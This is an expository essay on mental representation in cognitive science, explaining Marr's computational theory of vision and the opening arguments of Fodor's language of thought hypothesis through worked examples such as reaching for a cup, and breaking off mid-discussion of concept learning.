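# Mental representation in cognitive science: the arguments of Marr and Fodor and the case against them

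## What a mental representation is, and what critics deny

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly, such as the belief that it is raining. Many neuroscientists would also include certain patterns of firing in the visual part of the brain, such as one that stands for the colour of an approaching taxi. Cognitive science, the study of the mind across psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy, grew up around the proposal that minds perceive, think and act by building such states and computing over them. David Marr gave the proposal its most detailed form in a theory of vision, and Jerry Fodor gave it its most general defence with the hypothesis that people think in inner sentences. Various critics, starting with the psychologist James Gibson, have argued that much or all of cognition does not need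 mental representations.

The proposal has old roots. Aristotle compared the senses to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking its iron or gold. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano held that a phenomenon is mental because it is directed toward an object. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins its history of the topic with these two, and both leave unexplained how a thought inside a body can be about an object out in the world.

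### A cup, seen and unseen

A person at a desk reaches for a cup of coffee, drinks, and puts it back. Then the light goes out, and they reach for the cup again and find it. Light from the cup enters their eyes throughout the first reach, but during the second, nothing from the cup affects them until their fingers touch it. A classical cognitive scientist explains both reaches by saying that an inner state stands for the cup's position and guides the arm.

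The word "representation" can mean two things here. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, in this case a pattern of neural firing. The content is what the state is about, roughly that there is a cup forty centimetres ahead and a little to the right, and it determines what must be true for the state to be accurate. The philosopher Frances Egan points out in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a representation has its effects only through its vehicle. Nerve impulses move the arm, and the fact that they are about a cup has no additional effect.

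The relation is one-way, since the firing represents the cup but the cup does not represent the firing. Theorists also want the firing to represent the cup itself rather than the image on the retina, even though that image is the nearer cause. Some inner states have content more like a command than a report. A signal to close the fingers now is not true or false, though it can be the wrong signal to send.

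### Information and error

Suppose a colleague quietly moves the cup while the room is dark. The person reaches to the old place and finds nothing there. The error in their inner state explains why they missed.

Plenty of things carry information about the world without being able to go wrong like this. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave the standard account. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

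P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals are in the woods because the tracks depend, in a lawful way, on the animals. Dretske had a good reason for demanding a probability of exactly 1. If 0.91 were enough, then A could follow from B with probability 0.91, and B from C with probability 0.91, while A followed from C with a probability as low as about 0.83. Information would leak away along a chain in which no single link had lost it. The price of the strict definition is that false information does not exist. A fuel gauge that reads half full over an empty tank does not carry the information that there is petrol left.

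Many theorists also require that a representation have a consumer, a mechanism that uses it, and tree rings show why. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so the rings indicate its age, but severe droughts and fires can leave it with fewer rings than years. A forester who counts eighty rings on a stump and concludes that the tree lived eighty years may therefore be wrong. The error would be in the forester's belief and not in the rings, since nothing in the tree responds to how many there are.

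On Dretske's account, an inner structure becomes a belief when it acquires, through learning, the job of carrying a certain piece of information. A false belief is a structure doing that job badly. Markman and Dietrich, in *In Defense of Representation* (2000), give the example of someone who wakes at night, sees a dog on the bedroom floor, and finds in the morning that it was a heap of clothes. They keep Dretske's strict probability for the lowest level of processing, where something in the room really did trigger the visual features that go with dogs. Error arises at a higher level, where the judgement "dog" depends on those features with less than perfect reliability. The moved cup is a slightly different case, because that state was right when it formed and later went out of date. Whether learning or evolution can give a brain state a job definite enough to fix its content is a hard question,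 pressed hardest by enactivists, who see cognition as an organism's active engagement with its world.

### Computation and format

If the person's brain holds a state for the position of the cup, something still has to turn that state into a movement. Computation is the rule-governed transformation of inner states, which are identified by their form and not by their meaning. Egan explains it with an adding machine. A physical system adds if one can pair its states with numbers so that the states for *n* and *m* always cause the state for *n* + *m*. This involves two pairings. The first groups the machine's physical conditions (gear positions, say, or voltages) into symbols, and the second assigns numbers to the symbols. The gears turn as they do because of their shape and position, but whether the result is about the number five depends on the second pairing.

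Reaching may work in a similar way. Some theorists of motor control propose that the brain uses vector subtraction to take the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the cup is at (30, 40) and the hand is at (10, 15), in centimetres from the body, the result is (20, 25), so the hand must move 20 cm to the right and 25 cm forward. After the light goes out, the brain can do the same subtraction with a stored value for the cup's position. If the colleague has moved the cup, the hand will miss even though the subtraction is correct, because the process uses the stored value whether or not it is still accurate.

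Vehicles also come in different formats, and the format determines which computations are easy. A sentence-like representation puts separate symbols in an order, such as CUP LEFT-OF LAMP, and changing the order changes the claim. A map-like representation mirrors the layout of the desk, so distances within the vehicle correspond to distances between objects. Adding a lamp to the map therefore also fixes its distance from everything else on the map. A sentence can leave that distance open. It can also easily express that there is no cup on the desk, or that there is either a cup or a glass, which a plain map cannot do. Psychologists argued for years over which format underlies mental images, with Zenon Pylyshyn defending something sentence-like and Stephen Kosslyn something picture-like. Fodor's language of thought commits him to the sentence-like format. According to *Representations gone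 mental* (Morgan, 2013), proponents of the map-like format hold that inner structures count as representations because they function as internal models of things outside.

### How psychology came to need them

An internal model is a structured inner representation of some part of the world that can be used to predict or plan. The modern idea goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) noted that a person can predict whether a bridge will hold without building it, and described how this happens in three steps. The person translates outer events into symbols, derives further symbols by reasoning, and translates the result back into events, for example by building to the design. Machines could already do this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies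 into one that rises and falls as the water does. Craik called any physical system a model if it has the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates, and suggested that the nervous system contains such models.

Craik's case rested mostly on usefulness. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best, and prepare for dangers before they arrived. For example, someone with a model of a desk, rather than just a memory of where the cup stood, can foresee that reaching straight for the cup would knock over the lamp, and reach around it. But the usefulness of such a model does not show that brains have one, and Craik himself described the physiological evidence as scanty.

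Many psychologists of the time rejected inner models entirely. Behaviourists explained an animal's behaviour by its present stimuli and its history of rewards. In B. F. Skinner's best-known setup, a rat in a box learns that pressing a bar releases a food pellet. If the bar releases pellets only when a light flashes, the rat soon presses only then. Skinner could chart this behaviour without describing what went on inside the rat. In 1957 he extended the method to human speech.

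The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) that the extension was empty. Skinner held that subtle properties of a painting control the response of a person who looks at it and says "Dutch". Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, or asked about last summer's camping trip, and that Skinner would have to name a different controlling property each time. An observer who can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response cannot use it to predict the response. The stimulus can also be absent, since Chomsky had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by the man or the city. His positive argument starts from the fact that people constantly understand sentences unlike any they have met before. He concluded that each speaker has somehow internalised a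 grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language, and that no one will predict the behaviour of a complex organism without knowing its internal structure.

The argument against Skinner is strong but narrower than its reputation suggests. It shows that stimuli and rewards, in the strict laboratory sense, do not explain conversation. It does not settle what form the internalised grammar takes, and it has no direct bearing on actions such as reaching for a cup.

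The computer filled the gap. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions made of symbols, which are physical patterns, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and they applied this claim to human intelligence too.

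Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and offered three kinds of evidence for it. Programs built on the plan could solve puzzles, play chess and handle some natural language. Other programs modelled how people solve problems, and many of the mechanisms in one of them, the General Problem Solver, came from records of subjects thinking aloud. Newell and Simon also saw no serious rival, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. The first two kinds of evidence come largely from tasks that people do with symbols anyway, and the third holds only while there is no serious rival.

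### Three claims that can come apart

By the time the rivals arrived, the classical view had bundled together several ideas that do not stand or fall as one:

(a) Perception and action depend on a rich internal model.

(b) Even basic cognition involves states with content.

(c) Content is an objective fact about the brain.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks mainly disputes (a). Gibson, the dynamical theorist Tim van Gelder and the enactivists reject (a) too, and they also reject (b) for much or all of the cognition that doesn't involve language. Egan accepts the inner vehicles but rejects (c).

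Catching a ball shows how someone might drop (a) and keep (b). A fielder could estimate the ball's starting position and acceleration, compute where it will land, and run there. Or the fielder could run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, and reach the landing point without having computed it. The second method needs no model of the ball's flight, but it might still involve a state that stands for the ball's apparent speed and can misrepresent it. Reaching for a cup in view could work similarly, with the person watching the gap between hand and cup and closing it.

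Claim (b) is harder to pin down, because people disagree about how little a state needs in order to have content. Markman and Dietrich define a minimal "mediating state" as an internal state carrying information that a system uses to pursue its goals. By their definition even a thermostat has one, and a match held under it in a freezing room will make it behave as if the room were hot. If that is enough for representation, hardly anyone denies (b). Markman and Dietrich argue that critics object instead to extra properties that classical theories add, such as the states being enduring, discrete, compositional, abstract or governed by rules.

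The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject this compromise, because they hold that only linguistic thought is genuine representation. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical review of their work, objects that this makes the dispute merely verbal, since cognitive scientists could call their inner states "schmepresentations" and carry on as before. But the dispute is also about whether those states can be wrong. When a match heats a thermostat, either the thermostat gets the temperature wrong, or it is simply heated and the error exists only for the people who wanted a warm room. The same question arises for a brain state, and the answer matters if the state's being wrong is supposed to explain why someone reached for an object and missed.

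The second reach, in the dark, is difficult for anyone who denies (b) across the board. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, writes that opponents of representation still have to explain cognition directed at absent or abstract targets, and that their earlier replies have not been convincing. The cup is a mild case, though, because a person who keeps their eyes fixed on the spot where it stood may need little more than a held posture to find it again. Planning next year's holiday would be harder to explain without representations.

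Denying (c) raises a different kind of doubt. Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content* that most defenders of representation think a representational state has its content essentially, so a state with different content would be a different type of state. Her counterexample is the inner state that makes a frog lash out its tongue at passing insects. Philosophers have variously taken that state to represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the scientist's purpose settles which it represents, and the frog's biology does not. Someone explaining how the frog survives will say "fly", and someone explaining how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". The same would apply to the cup. If the theorists of motor control are right, the brain really does perform the subtraction, and the subtraction would get the hand to the same place whatever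 anyone took it to be about.

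## Marr: seeing as the construction of descriptions

A brain that finds a cup by subtracting the hand's position from the cup's must already have the cup's position, which the eye does not supply. The retina receives a pattern of light whose brightness at each point depends on the surface's shape and reflectance, the lighting, and the viewer's position. The brightness alone does not reveal how much each factor contributes. David Marr's theory of vision is an account of how a brain could separate these factors and arrive at a description of the cup.

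Marr came to the problem from neuroscience. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. It soon disappointed him, because even a correct theory of that kind would not have told anyone how to program a mechanical arm. Similarly, physiologists had found single cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but nobody could use the discovery to build a hand detector. In 1973 Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where researchers trying to make computers see had found that even extracting the edges from an image is hard. He died in 1980, aged thirty-five, and his book appeared two years later.

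### What a representation makes explicit

Marr (1982), in *Vision*, started from the ordinary answer to the question of what seeing is, which is "to know what is where by looking". If people can know this, he reasoned, their brains must somehow be able to represent it. He gave that step one sentence, and it is the step that Gibson and later critics reject. (Marr, for his part, thought that Gibson had vastly underrated how hard it is to detect surfaces.)

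Marr defined a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", along with an account of how the system describes any given thing. "Formal" means only that the system has symbols and rules for combining them. His example is numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The Arabic form makes explicit that the number is 3 × 10 + 7, and the binary form that it is 32 + 4 + 1. All three represent the same number, but they make different facts about it easy to see. It is easy to see that 1000 is a power of ten, but hard to see this in its binary form, 1111101000. Sixty-four is easier to recognize as a power of two in binary, where it is 1000000. Multiplication is also much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

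To understand vision, we therefore need to ask which facts about the cup a given inner description makes explicit and which ones later processes must work out. Asking whether the information is somewhere in the brain isn't enough, because all the information vision can use is already in the retinal image, just as the binary numeral 1111101000 already contains the fact that the number is a power of ten. Marr's definition does not explain how a state in the head comes to stand for one thing and not another, and he did not take up that question.

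### Three levels of explanation

Marr held that understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The level of computational theory concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers think a fair bill is. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the till should not matter. Splitting them into two piles and paying for each should not change the total. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr wrote that these four constraints define addition, but other operations satisfy them too. A shop could charge the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices, which would come to about 4.50 for an item at 3.00 and another at 4.00. Excluding this rule takes a further constraint, for instance that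 ten identical tins cost ten times as much as one. The gap is harmless for cash registers, but Marr's method depends on finding constraints that only one operation satisfies.

The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the device performs its task. A cash register might use Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the last digits first and carrying. With binary numerals, the procedure would look different but the total would be the same. The hardware level concerns what physically carries out the procedure. A register full of transistors may follow the same steps as a child with a pencil. Two programmers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that played noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

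In an earlier memo, *Representing Visual Information*, Marr (1977) named only two levels, the theory and the algorithm, and compared them to Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know of their language and how they perform. By the time of the book he had added hardware as a third level. He thought the levels were only loosely connected, so a phenomenon may need explaining at one and not at another. The afterimage of a light bulb is explained at the hardware level. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions, also needs explaining at another level. Some circuit in the brain must have two stable states, but the explanation must also include the fact that the drawing fits two different cubes. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying the flight of birds through feathers alone.

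The independence of the levels is open to dispute, and Marr raised the difficulty himself. His book ends with a conversation between a defender of the approach and an imaginary sceptic, which draws on lunches with Francis Crick and Tomaso Poggio. The sceptic suggests that a process might have two possible theories, a better one that is hard for neurons to carry out and a cruder one that is easier. The defender agrees, and thinks this has probably happened already. Berthold Horn had worked out equations that recover the shape of a surface from its shading, but people are not very good at this and probably rely on a simpler method that often goes wrong. The defender still considers Horn's equations indispensable background. This concession means that a proof that a computation would solve a problem is not evidence that brains perform it, and that such evidence can come only from experiments.

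### What vision is for

Stating a computational theory of vision requires knowing what vision is for, and Marr thought this differs from one animal to another. His main example of a simple visual system is the housefly's, which Werner Reichardt and Poggio had worked out in detail. About five separate, rigid and very fast systems control the fly's flight, with a delay of only 21 milliseconds between a visual stimulus and a change in turning force. When the visual field expands fast enough, because a surface is looming, the fly lands toward the centre of the expansion. When its feet touch, power to the wings stops. Another system makes it chase other flies, using the angle at which the target appears in its visual field and the rate at which that angle changes to set the turning force. This force would bring the fly to another fly a few inches away, so if an elephant a hundred yards off sets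 off the same chase, the fly will not reach it.

Marr judged it "extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of the visual world", and doubted that it has any conception of a surface. Of the claims distinguished earlier, he gave up (a) for the fly, since it has nothing like a rich internal model, but kept (b), because he still called the angle and its rate of change a representation, in the sense that the fly's visual system makes them explicit for its motor system.

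The concession also limits Marr's claim about people. We cannot conclude that an animal constructs a description of its surroundings just because it sees and acts well on what it sees. The argument has to rest on the specific things the animal uses its vision to do. Marr also allowed that human vision may contain subsystems rather like the fly's, for tasks such as following a moving target with the eyes. A critic can then ask how many human abilities work this way, and catching a ball is an obvious candidate.

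Marr took his answer for human vision in general from neurology. In October 1973 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington lectured at MIT on patients with damage to the parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the brain. Patients with damage on the right side could recognise a common object from an ordinary viewpoint, and could then give its name, its use and its rough weight. If Warrington showed them a pail from above, they failed to recognise it and vehemently denied that it could be a pail. Patients with damage on the left side had often lost their language, and could not name the object or explain what it was for. But they could show that they had grasped its shape, even from the unusual viewpoint.

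Marr concluded that the brain stores the shape of an object separately from its use, and that vision alone can provide the shape of an object the viewer has not recognised. The second conclusion contradicted the usual assumption in computer vision that a machine would need wide knowledge of the world just to divide up an image. One program identified a telephone partly by the rule that telephones are black and stand on desks. Marr then proposed that the main job of human vision is to derive a description of shapes and their arrangement in space, and that colour, texture and motion "could be hung off" such a theory.

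The evidence from the patients supports the two conclusions better than it supports the proposal. Two opposite patterns of loss are good evidence that shape and use depend on different parts of the brain, but they do not show that the main purpose of vision is to describe shape. Someone impressed by how people steer, catch and reach could start with action instead. Marr's choice to start with shape determined much of his theory, because he designed each later stage to help produce a description of shape.

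### From brightness to edges

Marr thought that no process could derive an object's shape from an image in one step. He proposed two intermediate descriptions, the primal sketch and the 2½-D sketch, and a final one, the 3-D model.

The primal sketch makes explicit where the brightness of the image changes and how those changes are arranged. Suppose that six neighbouring points have the brightness values

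10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50.

Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, with a peak at the edge. Subtracting again gives 0, 40, −40, 0. These second differences change sign where the dark half meets the bright half, between the third point and the fourth. Marr called such a change of sign a zero-crossing. A row that brightens steadily, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, has second differences of 0, 0, 0, 0 and no zero-crossing. This makes sense, because a wall that grows gradually lighter toward a window has no edge.

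Real images are noisy, and they contain changes at many scales, from the weave of a tablecloth to the soft border of a shadow. Marr and Ellen Hildreth therefore blurred the image before differentiating it. If *I* is the image, *G* a bell-shaped Gaussian weighting of width σ, and * the operation of sliding the weighting over the image and summing at each point, then the blurred image is *G* * *I*. The two-dimensional counterpart of the second difference is the Laplacian, ∇² = ∂²/∂*x*² + ∂²/∂*y*². Because

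∇²(*G* * *I*) = (∇²*G*) * *I*,

a single filter can do both jobs. At a distance *r* from its centre the filter has the value

∇²*G*(*r*) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − *r*²/2σ²) e^(−*r*²/2σ²).

The filter is shaped like an upside-down Mexican hat, with a central region of one sign and a surrounding ring of the other. With a small σ it picks up fine detail, and with a large σ only broad changes. The Laplacian treats all directions alike, so one filter can find edges at every orientation.

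Filters of different sizes give different sets of zero-crossings, which have to be combined. Marr relied on the fact that creases, scratches, shadow borders and the outlines of objects each have a particular location. So if zero-crossings turn up at the same position and orientation in filters of neighbouring sizes, one may attribute them to a single physical cause. The result is a list of edges, bars, blobs and line endings. One entry in his worked example is a blob at position (146, 21) with an orientation of 105, a contrast of 76, a length of 16 and a width of 6. Further processes group these items into larger ones, such as the stripes of a herringbone cloth.

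Some evidence for this scheme comes from what people can and cannot see. Leon Harmon made a portrait of Abraham Lincoln out of a few large square blocks of grey. Viewers see only blocks until they squint or defocus their eyes, and then they see Lincoln. Marr argued that coarse filters respond to the face all along, but no separate face enters the sketch because the edges of the blocks already account for those filters' zero-crossings. Harmon and Bela Julesz found that removing the middle range of detail, so that the fine and coarse zero-crossings no longer match, lets people see Lincoln behind a visible grid. The filters also have plausible counterparts in the eye, since many retinal cells are excited by light in a small disc and inhibited by light in the ring around it, or the reverse.

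All the relations in the primal sketch are relations in the image. The sketch can represent one edge as above another on the retina, but not where the edges are in the room. An edge in the sketch might be the rim of the cup, a painted stripe or the border of a shadow, and someone who wants to pick up the cup needs to know which.

### Two eyes

One way to get from the image to the surfaces is to compare the images from the two eyes. Each eye sees the cup from a slightly different angle, and the difference between the cup's positions in the two images, called disparity, depends on how far away it is. Once the brain has matched a point in one image with the same point in the other, the distance follows by trigonometry. The matching is the hard part, because if each eye sees four identical dots in a row, there are sixteen possible pairings, of which only four are right.

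Julesz had shown that people can solve this problem without relying on recognisable objects. He filled a square with random black and white cells, copied it, shifted a central patch of the copy sideways, and showed one version to each eye. Neither picture alone contains any shape, but together they give a vivid impression of a square floating in front of a background.

Marr and Poggio looked for facts about the world that would narrow down the possible pairings. A point on a surface has only one position at a time, so each item in one image should match at most one item in the other. They called this the uniqueness constraint. Matter also forms cohesive objects with mostly smooth surfaces, so disparity should change gradually nearly everywhere, with jumps only at object boundaries. This is the continuity constraint. Marr added the more obvious rule that two items can match only if they could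 come from the same mark on a surface, so black dots can match only black dots.

There is a short argument that these constraints suffice. Suppose that black dots cover 5% of each image. At the correct shift, 5% of positions contain a matching pair of dots. At any wrong shift, pairs occur only by chance, in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of positions. If disparity changes slowly enough, some patch of surface will be large enough to distinguish 5% from 0.25%, and the correct matches will stand out. This is only a sketch of a proof, and it assumes that surfaces are covered with randomly placed black dots. It is still a good example of a computational theory, because it explains why any procedure that respects the constraints will find the true depth.

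Marr and Poggio's first algorithm built the constraints into a network. Each node stands for one possible match. Nodes that would give the same dot two partners inhibit each other, which enforces uniqueness, and neighbouring nodes at the same disparity excite each other, which enforces continuity. The network starts with every possible match switched on, including the false ones, and updates repeatedly until it settles. It solved Julesz's pictures, even when the dots were sparse.

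People, however, do not perform the way the network does. The network needs no eye movements, but people who keep their eyes still can fuse the two images only over a small range, roughly 6 to 18 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), and see little structure in a complicated picture. Some people can fuse a pair in which one image is 15% larger than the other, and fusion is easy even when one image is badly out of focus. With certain pairs, people fuse the coarse pattern while the fine patterns in the two eyes compete, which suggests that the brain matches coarse and fine detail separately. Whitman Richards found people who were blind to all the disparities of near things, or to all those of far things. That is odd if the brain has many detectors, each for a narrow band of disparity, as the network requires. Marr also estimated that four rounds of updating would take neurons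 about 200 milliseconds, which he considered too slow, though he admitted that this argument was not compelling.

Marr and Poggio therefore replaced the algorithm while keeping the theory. In their second algorithm, the brain first matches the zero-crossings from the coarsest filter. These are far apart, so there are few false partners within range. The resulting rough depth guides the eyes, which brings the two eyes' finer zero-crossings close enough together to be matched in the same way. A memory stores the depths as they come in. Unlike the earlier network, this algorithm predicts that the range over which people can fuse images depends on filter width, which experimenters can measure with one eye closed.

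An experiment by Oliver Braddick complicates the theory itself. He made pairs of images in which every dot in one matches two dots in the other, a pattern that violates uniqueness at every dot and that real surfaces practically never produce. People see two planes of dots, one behind the other. Marr took this to mean that the brain relies on uniqueness without checking that it holds. His interpretation is reasonable, but it also shows that evidence about what people see can only weakly constrain a theory at the computational level.

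### From surfaces to objects

Besides comparing the images from the two eyes, the brain can get information about surfaces from motion, texture, shading and the curves of outlines. Marr proposed that it combines the results in the 2½-D sketch. For each direction from the viewer, the sketch makes explicit roughly how far away the visible surface is and, more precisely, which way the surface faces. It also marks the lines along which distance or orientation changes abruptly. Marr drew it as a field of little needles sticking out of the surfaces of a scene. Its coordinates are centred on the viewer because the information from these sources is also relative to the viewer. It is called 2½-D because it includes depth but leaves out surfaces the viewer can't see, such as the far side of a cup.

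Programmers at the time usually tried to cut an image directly into objects. Marr showed a photograph of two overlapping leaves with no usable change in brightness along part of the border between them. People still see the border easily. He concluded that the brain works out surfaces first and objects afterwards, without needing to know whether a surface belongs to a horse or a tree. Similarly, if you look at a textured ceiling with one eye through a narrow tube, the patch you see soon appears to face you squarely, even though you know it doesn't. Whatever records the orientation of surfaces therefore seems to be little affected by what the person knows.

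This is rather slight evidence for a central part of the theory, as Marr acknowledged. Psychologists had made no determined attempt to test the 2½-D sketch, and he wrote that it was unclear "even whether it in fact exists" in the sense he proposed.

The 2½-D sketch would be enough for reaching, which requires knowing where surfaces are relative to the viewer. But the whole description changes with every step the viewer takes, so it is a poor basis for recognition. Someone who stored such descriptions would need a separate one for each view of a hand, and could not easily tell a left hand from a right. Marr and Keith Nishihara therefore proposed a final stage, the 3-D model, which describes a shape in coordinates that belong to the object. In this model, the handle of a cup is at the side of its body wherever the viewer stands.

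To set up such coordinates, the brain has to find the object's natural axes, the lines along which it is elongated or about which it is symmetrical. The model of a human body has one axis for the whole, then axes for the torso, head, arms and legs. The arm has its own model with an upper arm and a forearm, and so on down to the fingers. The model locates each part relative to the part it belongs to, so moving an arm changes the relation between arm and torso but not the description of the hand. Recognition proceeds from the general to the specific through a stored catalogue, so a shape might match a four-legged animal first and then a horse. Marr excluded shapes that have no clear axes, such as a crumpled newspaper.

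A pail seen from above hides its long axis, because the axis points at the viewer. If the brain recognises pails by finding that axis, damage to the process that finds it would make a pail hard to recognise from above but still easy to recognise from the side, as it was for Warrington's patients with damage on the right side of the brain. Marr suggested this explanation but reported no test of it. He also mentioned that people readily recognise animals made of pipe cleaners, which have axes and almost nothing else.

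### What has lasted and what has changed

In the foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, Shimon Ullman, Marr's student and later his colleague, wrote that the levels of explanation had had a far-reaching influence on both neuroscience and cognitive science. Marr and Hildreth's analysis of edges had also lasted, contributing to the popular Canny edge detector. By 2010, both biologists and engineers accepted that the early stages of vision are complicated, which few people had believed in the 1960s.

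The 3-D model had fared worse, as later experiments and computer work challenged the idea that people recognise things mainly through descriptions that are independent of viewpoint. Engineers had switched almost entirely to methods that store how an object looks from various directions, with impressive results. Ullman pointed out that Marr had never excluded such stored views, and had called knowledge of them indispensable in a 1973 working paper. Ullman himself thought that the brain uses both kinds of description, and that three-dimensional models would be necessary for harder tasks such as recognising actions. Since then, neural networks trained on large collections of photographs have taken over object recognition in engineering. Their designers do not build in zero-crossings or catalogues of axes, but the networks learn inner states of their own. Their success therefore counts against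 Marr's particular sequence of descriptions more than against inner descriptions as such.

Signals from later to earlier stages of visual processing are harder to fit into the theory. Marr wanted the early stages to work independently, using only general knowledge about surfaces. But recordings from single cells and brain imaging suggest that higher visual areas significantly affect processing in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. A person's expectations and attention may therefore affect even the detection of edges. A defender of inner descriptions can accept this, because the visual system could still construct descriptions if later ones influenced earlier ones. However, the evidence counts against Marr's strict order, in which the visual system turns an image into a sketch, then a description of surfaces, and then a description of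 an object such as a cup.

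## Fodor: thinking as operations on inner sentences

Marr's theory stops once the visual system has described the cup. The person at the desk must also want coffee and believe the cup contains some before reaching for it. Jerry Fodor's theory is about states of this kind and how one leads to another.

Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, because each joins an attitude, such as believing or wanting, to a proposition, such as that there is coffee in the cup. On Fodor's representational theory of mind, having a propositional attitude means standing in a certain relation to an inner symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives an exact version. A person believes that *p* if and only if there is a mental representation *S* such that

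the person stands in relation *B* to *S*, and *S* means that *p*.

Wanting works the same way, with a different relation in place of *B*. The relations are computational, meaning they consist in what the mind does with the symbol. When a symbol serves as a belief, the person reasons from it and acts on it to get what they want. Theorists often speak of symbols in a "belief box" or a "desire box". If the symbol for COFFEE IS IN THE CUP is in the belief box, the person may reach for the cup, and if it is in the desire box, they may fill it.

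According to the language of thought hypothesis, the symbols also combine like words in a sentence, so the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. William of Ockham developed a theory of such a mental language around 1323, but philosophers had largely dropped the idea by the seventeenth century. Fodor revived it in 1975.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett soon challenged Fodor's theory with the case of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful to anyone playing against the program, but nothing in the program stated such a rule. Fodor answered by separating symbols from the rules that govern them. The program has symbols for positions on the board, and its tendency to bring out the queen comes from the way it processes them. He also restricted his theory to attitudes that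 are causing something. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but they need no inner sentence saying so until the question comes up.

### An inference without meaning

Suppose a machine keeps a list of strings and follows a single rule. It looks for a string containing the mark ">", compares whatever stands to the left of the mark, letter by letter, with the other strings on the list, and if it finds a match, it adds whatever stands to the right. The list starts as

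gav > muk

gav

The machine finds a match and adds "muk". It has done nothing except compare shapes and copy them.

Suppose "gav" means that the cup is full, "muk" that the cup is heavy, and ">" if–then. Then the machine has reasoned that if the cup is full, it is heavy; that the cup is full; and therefore that it is heavy. Logicians count an if–then sentence as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So whenever "gav > muk" and "gav" are both true, "muk" is true as well, whatever "gav" and "muk" mean. The machine's rule therefore never leads from truth to falsehood, even though the machine cannot detect truth.

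The interpretation of the symbols has to suit the rule. If ">" meant "or", the machine could go from "the cup is full or cracked" and "the cup is full" to "the cup is cracked". A different machine might find "muk" on its list and add "gav", which would be just as mechanical but a familiar fallacy. Following formal rules therefore does not guarantee good reasoning. Fodor took from modern logic and Alan Turing's work on computing machines the idea that a physical process can reason well even though it responds only to the shapes of symbols. He thought this explained how a brain could be rational.

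Deduction is the easy case, however. Most everyday reasoning reaches conclusions that are only probable. Nobody has found rules operating on the shapes of sentences that handle this reasoning as well as the rules of logic handle deduction. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the classical theory depends on the hope that such rules exist.

### The arguments of 1975

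Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) starts from what psychologists already assumed. Fodor wrote that the only remotely plausible models of cognitive processes treat them as computations. A computation needs a system of representations to operate on, and remotely plausible theories are better than none, so psychologists are provisionally committed to an inner system of representation. Fodor supported the claim about models with arguments from considered action, concept learning and perception.

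Someone who considers reaching straight for the cup or going around the lamp believes that both options are open. They predict what would probably follow from each, rank the outcomes, and choose on the basis of the ranking and the probabilities. To do this, they must represent the options and their outcomes, including a broken lamp, even if the lamp never breaks. A behaviourist explains actions by their causes in the environment, which cannot include an accident that never happened. Fodor argued that the system of representation must be able to form indefinitely many representations, because people can deal with new situations and there is no obvious limit to how complicated these may be. Some of the representations must also be capable of being true or false. He granted that people often act without deliberating, but his argument needs only that they sometimes deliberate.

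In a typical experiment on concept learning, people sort cards that show red or black squares and circles. The experimenter rewards them only when they put the red circles and black squares together. After enough trials they sort correctly, even with cards they have not seen before. Fodor argued that they must be forming hypotheses about the rule and testing them against the rewards, so they need some way to represent both the hypotheses and the rewards. But any set of trials fits indefinitely many rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that all the emeralds anyone has observed fit the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but equally fit the hypothesis that emeralds are green if observed so far and blue otherwise. Learners must therefore prefer some hypotheses in advance, presumably the simpler ones, and how simple a hypothesis is depends on the vocabulary used to express it.

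Fodor's best evidence here came from work by Jerome Bruner and colleagues. People find it easier to learn to pick out the red triangles than to pick out the things that are either not red or not triangles, even though both rules sort the cards into the same two piles. The difference in difficulty makes sense if people represent a rule in a particular form and some forms are harder to work with. But the subjects could speak, and may have been putting their hypotheses into English.

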